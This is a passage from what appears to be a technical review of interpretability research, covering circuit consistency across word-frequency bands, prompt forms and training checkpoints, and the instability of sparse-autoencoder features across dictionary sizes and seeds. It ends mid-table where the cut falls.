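In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a team at the Technical University of Darmstadt tested whether models use different circuits for common and rare words. The main task was pure copying. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The team divided words into four bands by their frequency in the Pile and drew all the words in a prompt from the same band. In a control condition, the words came from all four bands, with common words more likely. The team matched the bands for word length and used only lowercase words, since rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised.

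They ran ACDC three times in each of the five conditions, drawing new words each time, on five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also had more edges. A researcher who compared only the edges could have concluded that the models have specialised circuitry for rare words.

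The team checked this with a cross-condition transfer test, which means running a circuit extracted under one condition on prompts from another. If the conditions rely on different computations, the circuit should do worse on the other condition's prompts. They began with a core of edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. In the largest model, this core reached an accuracy of only 12% by itself. They then added the edges specific to one band and measured the gain in accuracy:

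transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own prompts

A transfer efficiency of 100% means the added edges help as much on the other bands as on the band they came from, and a value near 0% means they help only on their own band. In the largest model, the gain was 75.6 percentage points on the band's own prompts and 73.3 points on the others, for a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest value was 81%, in the 70-million-parameter model, which got only 30% to 67% of the prompts right to begin with. Adding the same number of random edges gave a gain of no more than 3 points.

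The edges that ACDC selected in at least three of the five conditions formed a looser core, which recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Circuits from repeated runs on a single band were also interchangeable. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs, but the circuits did about as well on each other's prompts as on their own.

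In the largest model, circuits transferred better from rare words to common words than in the other direction. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words. The team attributes this to size, since the rare-word circuits contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits plus additional ones. Results from a second task, subject–verb agreement, support that explanation. When the team repeated the core analyses on this task, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer was better from common words to rare words. Transfer efficiency on this task was 94% to 99%.

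The team also overwrote the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band, without using the extracted circuits. In models of 160 million parameters or more, doing this at the best layer switched the output to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. However, the best layers were late, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows that the bands represent the answer in the same way, but it is weaker evidence that they compute it in the same way.

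### How strict the test has to be

All the accuracies above come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that ACDC selected. Many studies use the far more lenient source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. In the largest model, the core of edges common to all conditions had 12% accuracy at edge level and about 97% at source level. Source-level evaluation restores most of the missing edges, so an incomplete circuit looks almost complete and the differences between circuits disappear.

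The results also depend on how researchers replace the activations outside the circuit. The transfer efficiencies of 81% to 97% come from resample ablation. With mean ablation, they ranged from 66% to 96%, and the largest model had the lowest value. The advantage on a band's own prompts was not statistically significant in any model, but this comparison is less informative because the core hardly worked at all in the larger models.

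To check that their procedure could detect specialisation if it existed, the Darmstadt team built a task that needs two different computations. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that open with one of two cues. After the first cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a query token and copy the token that followed it. After the second, it has to look up the query in a memorised table and ignore the rest of the prompt. Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in all but the first layer broke the copying but not the table lookup, while ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers broke the table lookup but not the copying.

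The team then ran their usual procedure on those six models. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, whose sizes alone would give 0.14. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency −0.06). The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct. The team acknowledges that a model built to have two separate routes is an easy case, and that a pretrained model with competing mechanisms might be harder.

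Describing a circuit only by its edges can also leave out differences between conditions. ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so two bands that used the same edge at different positions would look alike. The team did not examine the features inside a component either. Two conditions could send different information along the same edge, and every transfer test in the study would still succeed.

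### One head, two kinds of input

Another study did look at what travels along the edges. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt with a method called ACC++, which needs only one run of the model and no altered prompt. It builds on the way a head decides where to attend. If x and y are the residual streams at two positions, the head's raw score for attending from the first to the second is

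xᵀ Ω y

where Ω is the product of the two matrices that the head uses to compare positions. A singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, one for each position. ACC++ treats each pair as a channel through which earlier components can affect the head's attention. It removes their contributions, starting with the most important, until the head's attention to that position falls below a threshold. The contributions it had to remove are the signals that caused the head to attend there. ACC++ then repeats the procedure for the heads that wrote those signals, and so works its way back through the model.

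IOI prompts put the names in one of two orders. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right answer is the first name, and researchers call this order ABBA. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is the second name, and the order is called BABA. When Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits of GPT-2 small by similarity, they got one cluster for each order. In Pythia-160M they got more clusters, which were small and followed the wording of the sentence. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language.

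Head 9.9, one of the name movers that Wang and colleagues identified, appears in both GPT-2 clusters and has the same role in each, but it finds the right name in different ways. Its incoming signals for the two name orders are very different, with a negative cosine similarity. In the BABA circuit, four heads mark the right name as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attends to the name with that mark. This cannot work for ABBA prompts, where the right name comes first, and there the head relies on more general signs of parallel structure.

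The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the clusters, which don't depend on them. A language model wrote the descriptions, and for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, the description fitted the signal significantly better than it fitted random text.

Other work also finds circuits that vary with the form of the prompt. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small, and the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. The number of groups can depend on how similar circuits must be to count as one group. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand. The circuits formed about five groups at one similarity threshold, including one for problems with equally long operands, but only one group at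 a looser threshold.

These results are compatible with those from Darmstadt, because changing word frequency in a copying task doesn't change the required steps, whereas changing the order of the names removes a cue the model was using. But clusters of edges or signals are still only structural evidence, and Franco and colleagues did not test whether the ABBA circuit works on BABA prompts.

### Transfer between versions of a task

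Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran transfer tests on changes of this kind. They made several variants of each of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to an IOI sentence or by changing it from active to passive, and extracted a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG. They scored circuits by faithfulness F, which is 1 when the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 when it does no better than a model with the whole circuit ablated. If Cᵢ is the circuit from variant i and Dⱼ is the set of test prompts for variant j, then

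shortfall = F(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − F(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

The circuit from variant i fails to transfer if this shortfall is larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts.

They tested 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. All nine pairs from a task of completing repeated sequences transferred both ways, which agrees with the Darmstadt result on copying, but none of the seven IOI pairs in GPT-2 small did. The largest group of pairs came from a task in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. On this task, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

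Structural overlap would have been a poor predictor of transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

A failed transfer is stronger evidence that two circuits differ than a successful transfer is that they are the same. Rai and colleagues show why with a dataset that was half addition and half questions about boxes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, and almost all of its edges came from at least one of the separate circuits. A circuit can therefore work under two conditions because it contains two mechanisms. This may explain many of the pairs that transferred in only one direction, since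 a circuit that includes everything required for the other variant will work on both. Testing both directions and keeping the circuits small each rule out some of these cases.

A test that counts only right answers can also miss differences. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared four IOI circuits with GPT-2 small prompt by prompt, including the one Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under mean ablation, the circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the hand-found circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The original circuit had therefore left out computations that help determine the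 model's choice. Two circuits could both lack such computations and still pass a transfer test based on accuracy, so a stricter test would also check whether each circuit reproduces the model's mistakes under the other condition.

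## Feature dictionaries retrained on one model with a new size or seed

Researchers can also retrain an SAE on the same frozen model with a larger dictionary or another seed. The model's computation doesn't change, so every difference between the two dictionaries comes from the SAE.

### One latent becomes several

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. The smallest SAE, with 512 latents, had a single latent for base64, a code that writes binary data mostly as letters and digits. That latent seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, three latents covered the same strings, with one firing mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on strings that decode to ordinary text. An SAE with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents. Bricken and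 colleagues named this pattern feature splitting.

The narrower latents reflected a real difference in the model's predictions. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never directly follows a single-digit token. The digit latent therefore gave digits much less weight as the next token than the letter latent did.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". A smaller dictionary would represent roughly the same content with broader latents, so size would affect only the level of detail. Their own examples only partly fit this picture, because latents for technical writing both split and merged from one dictionary size to the next across the three sizes they compared.

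Many latents stay almost the same when the SAE's size changes. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) paired each latent of a small SAE with its closest counterpart in a larger one. In the model's early layers, over 80% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In deeper layers, 55% to 65% did, although the average similarity was still about 0.90.

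### General latents with gaps

Some splits are harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that an SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B had one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Together they still pick out the words that begin with that letter.

They also found a less orderly kind of split, which they called absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on certain inputs because a narrower latent has taken over its contribution there. The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction u and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction v, both of length 1. On the word "short", the activation contains u + v. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents at strength 1, so the common L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations,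 is 2. If the "short" latent instead points along (u + v)/√2, it can reconstruct the same vector by itself at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off, or the reconstruction would contain u twice.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one feature occur only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the narrower feature was present. Its decoder direction stayed correct, so comparing decoder directions alone would not have revealed the failure.

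To look for the same effect in Gemma 2 2B, they prompted the model to name the first letter of a word. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the model's activations. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

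The direction of latent 1085, the "short" latent, had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it had a far larger effect on the model's preference for the letter S than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect, so the latent had been carrying the information about the first letter.

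Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including some on Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active latents. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely silent and one other latent dominates. A label such as "starts with S" can therefore fit the strongest examples of a latent in each of two dictionaries, even though each latent has its own exceptions that the label doesn't mention.

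### Moving latents between dictionaries

A larger SAE might add information that a smaller one lacks, or it might describe the same information in more detail. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a way to separate the two. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, they could move terms from one SAE to another, which they called stitching:

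1. They added a single latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A lower error means that the latent supplies information the smaller SAE had missed, and they called such latents novel. A higher error means that the combined SAE now represents the same information twice. They called these reconstruction latents.
2. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they looked for a shortcut. Latents whose closest counterpart in the smaller SAE had a cosine below 0.7 mostly lowered the error, and latents above 0.7 mostly raised it. They sorted the rest by that threshold.
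3. They added all the novel latents to the smaller SAE.
4. They linked each reconstruction latent to the older latents it resembled, and swapped each linked group as a whole.

Steps 3 and 4 both reduced the error on average. Leask and colleagues repeated them to move in four stages from the SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest SAE. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fires, the smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so small dictionaries miss some features as well as representing others coarsely.

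Gerasimov and colleagues adopted the 0.7 threshold from this experiment as their standard for a match. But Leask and colleagues found a lower threshold for two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, where additions changed from helpful to harmful at about 0.4.

### Taking latents apart

Step 4 also revealed latents that each resembled several older latents. Splitting cannot explain these, because it turns one latent into several. Leask and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE had combined older latents. Their example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have one for every combination, and needs only one. Training for sparsity favours the nine combinations even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

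If large dictionaries contain combinations of features, it should be possible to break them down. Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and described each direction with about four of them. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, Germany, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

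In a test of these decompositions, a language model read descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and had to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also pointed in similar directions to the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. These results are good evidence that latents in large dictionaries are partly made of latents from smaller ones. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the "Einstein" latent may contain a good deal that its listed parts leave out.

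Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields units that are unique, complete and indivisible, because small dictionaries omit some features and large ones add features that are combinations of others. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

### The same size with another seed

Two dictionaries that differ only in seed have the same number of latents, so differences between them can't be due to one having room for finer detail. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size on GPT-2 small and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart in the other SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

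*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports much less agreement. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched the latents one-to-one twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

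Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, and about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell as they compared more SAEs, but it was levelling off above zero, which suggests that each new run would produce some latents not found in the others.

Latents without a counterpart were generally harder to explain, but many were intelligible, so a clear description doesn't guarantee that a latent will appear again in a retrained SAE. One such latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict quite accurately where it fired. The latent it was matched with in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words.

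The overlap also depended on how the SAE enforced sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero, while a ReLU SAE relies on the L1 penalty. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Among TopK SAEs, overlap fell with a larger k or dictionary and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, because a larger k reduces both absorption and overlap.

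### How often each latent comes back

A comparison of two runs classifies a latent as shared or not, but can't tell a latent that nearly always appears from one that happened to appear twice. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, all on the same data in the same order. They took one SAE as the reference and checked every one of its latents against the other 95 dictionaries. If dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, its estimated reappearance probability is

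pᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a latent whose cosine with dᵢ is at least 0.7) / 95

A latent with a match in 76 of the other SAEs has a probability of 0.8. The average across the dictionary was about 0.75, but relatively few latents were near the middle of the scale. About 52% were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

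Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents from the reconstruction damaged it much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. It also did much more damage to GPT-2's predictions when they fed the reconstruction back into the model. The unstable latents' rarity alone doesn't explain the difference. An average stable latent fired on 0.44% of tokens and an average unstable one on 0.18%, so four unstable latents together fired more often than one stable latent.

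Unstable latents typically detect fragments of spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often detect phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable latents. GPT-5 sorted latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

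Whether features reappear also distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, which automatic descriptions may fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still received descriptions that scored well.

They then compared SAE types on the same layer, each with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active latents, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

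| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible type and the least accurate here, but their lower accuracy does not fully account for their stability. A ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and a TopK SAE with 32 both explained about 86% of the variance, yet 76% of the ReLU SAE's latents were stable, compared with 62% of the TopK SAE's.

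### Why one figure is 30% and another 75%

The average reappearance probability is the share of a dictionary's features that have a match in a typical other run, so the 75% from Gerasimov and colleagues and the 30% from Paulo and Belrose are the same kind of quantity. But they come from different models, dictionary sizes and places in the network (the residual stream in GPT-2, the output of an MLP block in Llama), and the rules for a match differ.

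Switching between best match and one-to-one matching hardly changes such shares, but requiring the encoder directions to agree as well can lower them greatly. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied both a decoder-only rule and the rule of Paulo and Belrose to SAEs they had trained on images of handwritten digits. In one standard setup, 48.3% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the stricter rule.

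Both teams trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, so their results on that model can be compared more closely. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of latents at layer 7 were stable, so the average share with a match must have been higher than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose reported. The difference in matching rules probably explains part of this gap, though the training text and the place in the network also differed.

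The effect of dictionary size on stability varies. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. A larger model can also have a more stable dictionary. Gemma 2 2B is far larger than GPT-2, but at most 4.2% of its latents were unstable at any of the layers and dictionary sizes that Gerasimov and colleagues tried.

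According to Barez and colleagues' summary of the literature, often fewer than half of the latents stay the same across seeds. This is a good reason to be cautious about individual latents, but no single percentage measures the share of a model's features that are real, because each figure was obtained with one model, one kind of SAE and one matching rule.

### Unstable latents in a stable region

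An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of many possible descriptions of something that every run captures. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility. The directions of individual unstable latents changed from run to run, but as a group they lay in much the same region. The main axes of the unstable set from one seed described the unstable latents of other seeds nearly as well as those seeds' own axes did. By a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions effectively uses, the unstable latents occupied about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream, and an equally large set of stable latents occupied about 620.

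We would expect this if many different directions within a region work equally well for the SAE, as in the example of the animals' size and danger. To check that this could produce the pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though their shared region was much more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

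The artificial data show that a crowded plane is enough to cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises the same way. A region of 450 or more dimensions is also far less specific than a plane, so knowing that an unstable latent will fall somewhere inside it reveals little about what that latent will detect.

Properties of a whole dictionary can be more stable across retraining than its individual latents. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve differential equations. Latents matched across SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the latents' causal effects were gave similar results for separately trained networks.

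### When theory guarantees a unique dictionary

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that suitable SAEs can be highly consistent, rejecting the pessimistic reading of these results. Their TopK SAEs scored 0.80 on language-model activations. This score is the average cosine similarity between matched latents, not the share of latents that recur. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would still be 0.80, but half of the latents would fall short of the usual threshold.

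Their theoretical argument adapts an older theorem about sparse codes. Two SAEs must have the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents, if three conditions hold. Both SAEs must reconstruct the data perfectly with k active latents per input. In each dictionary, no two different combinations of at most k latents can add up to the same vector. The data must also cover enough combinations.

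Real SAEs don't meet these conditions. The TopK SAE in the table above leaves about 11% of the variance unexplained. The theorem's guarantee also uses a data set of

k · C(F, k)²

examples, where F is the number of latents and C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. With 16 latents and 3 active, that is 940,800. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, it is a number with more than 360 digits. Less data can be enough in practice. Song and colleagues used 50,000 artificial examples in the small case, and their TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97.

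The condition on combinations is the more serious obstacle. If three latents lie in a plane and one points between the other two, a mixture of those two can replace it, and the solution is no longer unique. The 20 crowded features in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data break the condition in this way. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a related problem. Because activations cannot be negative, an SAE may need two latents with nearly opposite directions where a signed code would need only one, and such pairs are known to hinder unique recovery.

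On the artificial data of Song and colleagues, TopK did much better than a standard ReLU SAE, which scored 0.63. On GPT-2, however, Paulo and Belrose found the ReLU type more stable, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The results may conflict because the artificial test used the correct dictionary size and k by design, while nobody knows the correct values for a language model, or whether there are any.

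### Attempts to make dictionaries more stable

To build a better dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs from different runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It did slightly better on two of four standard benchmark measures and slightly worse on the other two.

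Pooling therefore makes a dictionary more reproducible with little loss of accuracy, but it requires training several SAEs. During the final training, some of the selected latents drifted towards directions with lower reappearance probabilities. These less stable directions must have helped the reconstruction, so selecting for stability can discard useful information. Pooling also mostly leaves out directions in the unstable region rather than identifying the right ones.

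Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the encoder and decoder weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents died during training with the penalty, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 when 40 latents were active per token. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

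The surviving latents were more useful for changing the model's output. Adding a latent's direction during text generation moved the text towards the expected topic in 13.0% of trials, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. This comparison excludes latents for which a language model couldn't write a valid description, including 115 of the 300 sampled survivors. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mainly by finding a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents to test this.

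A third approach puts the latents in a fixed order. Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once, so that, for example, the first few hundred latents must reconstruct activations reasonably well by themselves. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) extended this to every possible cut-off, so that each latent has its own place in the order. On artificial data, the average cosine between learned and true directions was 0.81 with their method and 0.48 with an ordinary SAE.

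On Gemma 2 2B, the ordered SAEs agreed better across seeds than a Matryoshka SAE among roughly the first 1,000 of 4,096 latents, but less well over the whole dictionary. A fixed order removes the arbitrary numbering of latents, but one-to-one matching already handles that. The harder problem is that the second dictionary may not contain the same directions at all. Nesting seems to help somewhat with this, because HierarchicalTopK, which also has to work at several levels of detail, had far fewer unstable latents than TopK.

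### What a split implies about the model

Splitting is a change in how the SAE distributes information among its latents. It is not evidence that the model has changed or that one of its mechanisms has divided. Gemma 2 2B still represented the first letter of "short" when latent 6510 did not activate, and the probe could read it. The researcher sets the number of latents in a dictionary before training, so that number is not a count of the model's features.

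Splitting shows that the model's activations differ between the narrower cases, and sometimes that its predictions do too. In the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues, a broad latent for the word "the" in mathematical text favoured continuations such as "denominator" and "remainder". A narrower latent from a larger SAE, specific to machine learning, favoured "dataset" and "classifier". Splitting does not show that the model computes such cases separately, because an SAE that trains for sparsity can produce a "blue square" latent from a network that processes colour and shape independently. Researchers would have to intervene on the model itself to test whether it computes them separately.

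These experiments also provide a baseline for comparing SAEs from different checkpoints. For the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, changing only the SAE's seed would make about a quarter of the latents seem to disappear between two checkpoints, even if the checkpoints had identical weights.

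## Circuits followed through training

Attention heads, unlike SAE latents, do not have to be matched between checkpoints, but researchers still have to check whether each head does the same job. The founding study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), concluded that individual heads join and leave a circuit while its algorithm stays the same. Later work has largely confirmed that the heads change, but has found limits to the claim that the algorithm stays the same.

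### Four tasks over 300 billion tokens

Tigges and colleagues studied Pythia models on four tasks that even small models can learn. The first two were IOI and Greater-Than. The third was to continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he" rather than "she", and the fourth was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". They used EAP-IG to score the edges of six models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at each checkpoint. They took the circuit to be the smallest set of top-scoring edges that recovered at least 80% of the full model's performance.

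Most models learned a given task after a similar number of tokens, and extra parameters did not speed up learning beyond a certain size. On IOI, the models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest. The 6.9-billion and 12-billion models, which the team tested only for behaviour, learned about as slowly as the 160-million model. The attention heads responsible for these abilities also emerged at similar points in training. Name movers, for example, emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. The models saw the training data in the same order, which may partly explain the similar timing.

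### One head takes another's place

Tigges and colleagues used the copying test from the original IOI study to find name movers. For Greater-Than, they looked for successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday".

In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one near 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance on the two tasks stayed steady throughout.

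The copying test shows what a head would write if it attended to a name, not how much the model relies on the head. Role scores that take little compute can be misleading about that reliance. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compared two such scores, one based on where a head attends, with ablation results at checkpoints of three models, and neither score tracked the heads' function over training. In their analysis of the IOI algorithm, Tigges and colleagues guarded against this problem by counting a head only if ablating it also weakened the model's preference for the right name.

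They measured how much each whole circuit changed by the Jaccard overlap between its nodes at different checkpoints. Larger models had more stable circuits, with higher overlaps and fewer sudden drops. Even so, the gendered-pronoun circuit changed substantially late in training. Overlap with the final circuit fluctuated on every task but rose over time. Some of the fluctuation may come from the 80% cut-off, since a small change in a node's score can move it into or out of the circuit.

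Larger models also had larger circuits, with more heads sharing the same role. The correlation between a model's size and its average number of circuit nodes was 0.6 for gendered pronouns, 0.72 for IOI and for subject–verb agreement, and 0.9 for Greater-Than. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the Greater-Than correlation is significant on its own.

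### Testing whether the algorithm stays the same

Tigges and colleagues first worked out how Pythia-160M solves IOI at the end of training. The main steps, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one, match those in GPT-2 small. Pythia also relies on copy suppression heads, which lower the scores of names that the model is already predicting. These heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, where they mainly lower the wrong name's score. The larger Pythia models use duplicate token heads to detect the repetition, while Pythia-160M detects it without them.

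The team then used path patching to give each step a score at each checkpoint:

score = total effect of the heads that pass the tests for that step / total effect of all heads on that step

For the last step, the score is the total direct effect of the name movers and copy suppression heads on the difference between the two names' scores, divided by the total for all heads. If these heads had a total effect of 6 and all heads together had 8, the score would be 75%. The other two scores measure the share of the influence on the name movers that comes from S-inhibition heads, and the share of the influence on the S-inhibition heads that comes from induction and duplicate token heads.

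The team classified the heads again at each checkpoint, so a score can stay high even if different heads fill the roles. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and scores for the last step were above 70%. The scores did not shift sharply when individual heads gained or lost a role. This is good evidence that the roles persist when the heads filling them change.

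However, the scores test for only one template, the circuit found at the end of training. A complete change of algorithm would have lowered them, because the denominator includes heads outside the template. A second mechanism running alongside the first would be harder to detect. At a score of 70%, unclassified heads account for the other 30% of the effect, and what those heads do could change completely without altering the score. The totals also cover only attention heads, so a parallel route through the MLP blocks would not lower the scores. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied simple tasks in one model family, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

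### An early mechanism that the final circuit hides

The team calculated these scores only from the point when every type of head in the template had appeared. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) examined earlier training in *Copying Before Suppression* and found that Pythia models temporarily prefer the wrong name. At step 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens, Pythia-160M chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, although its general language modelling was improving. The same dip occurred in nine other training runs at this size.

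| Pythia-160M | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
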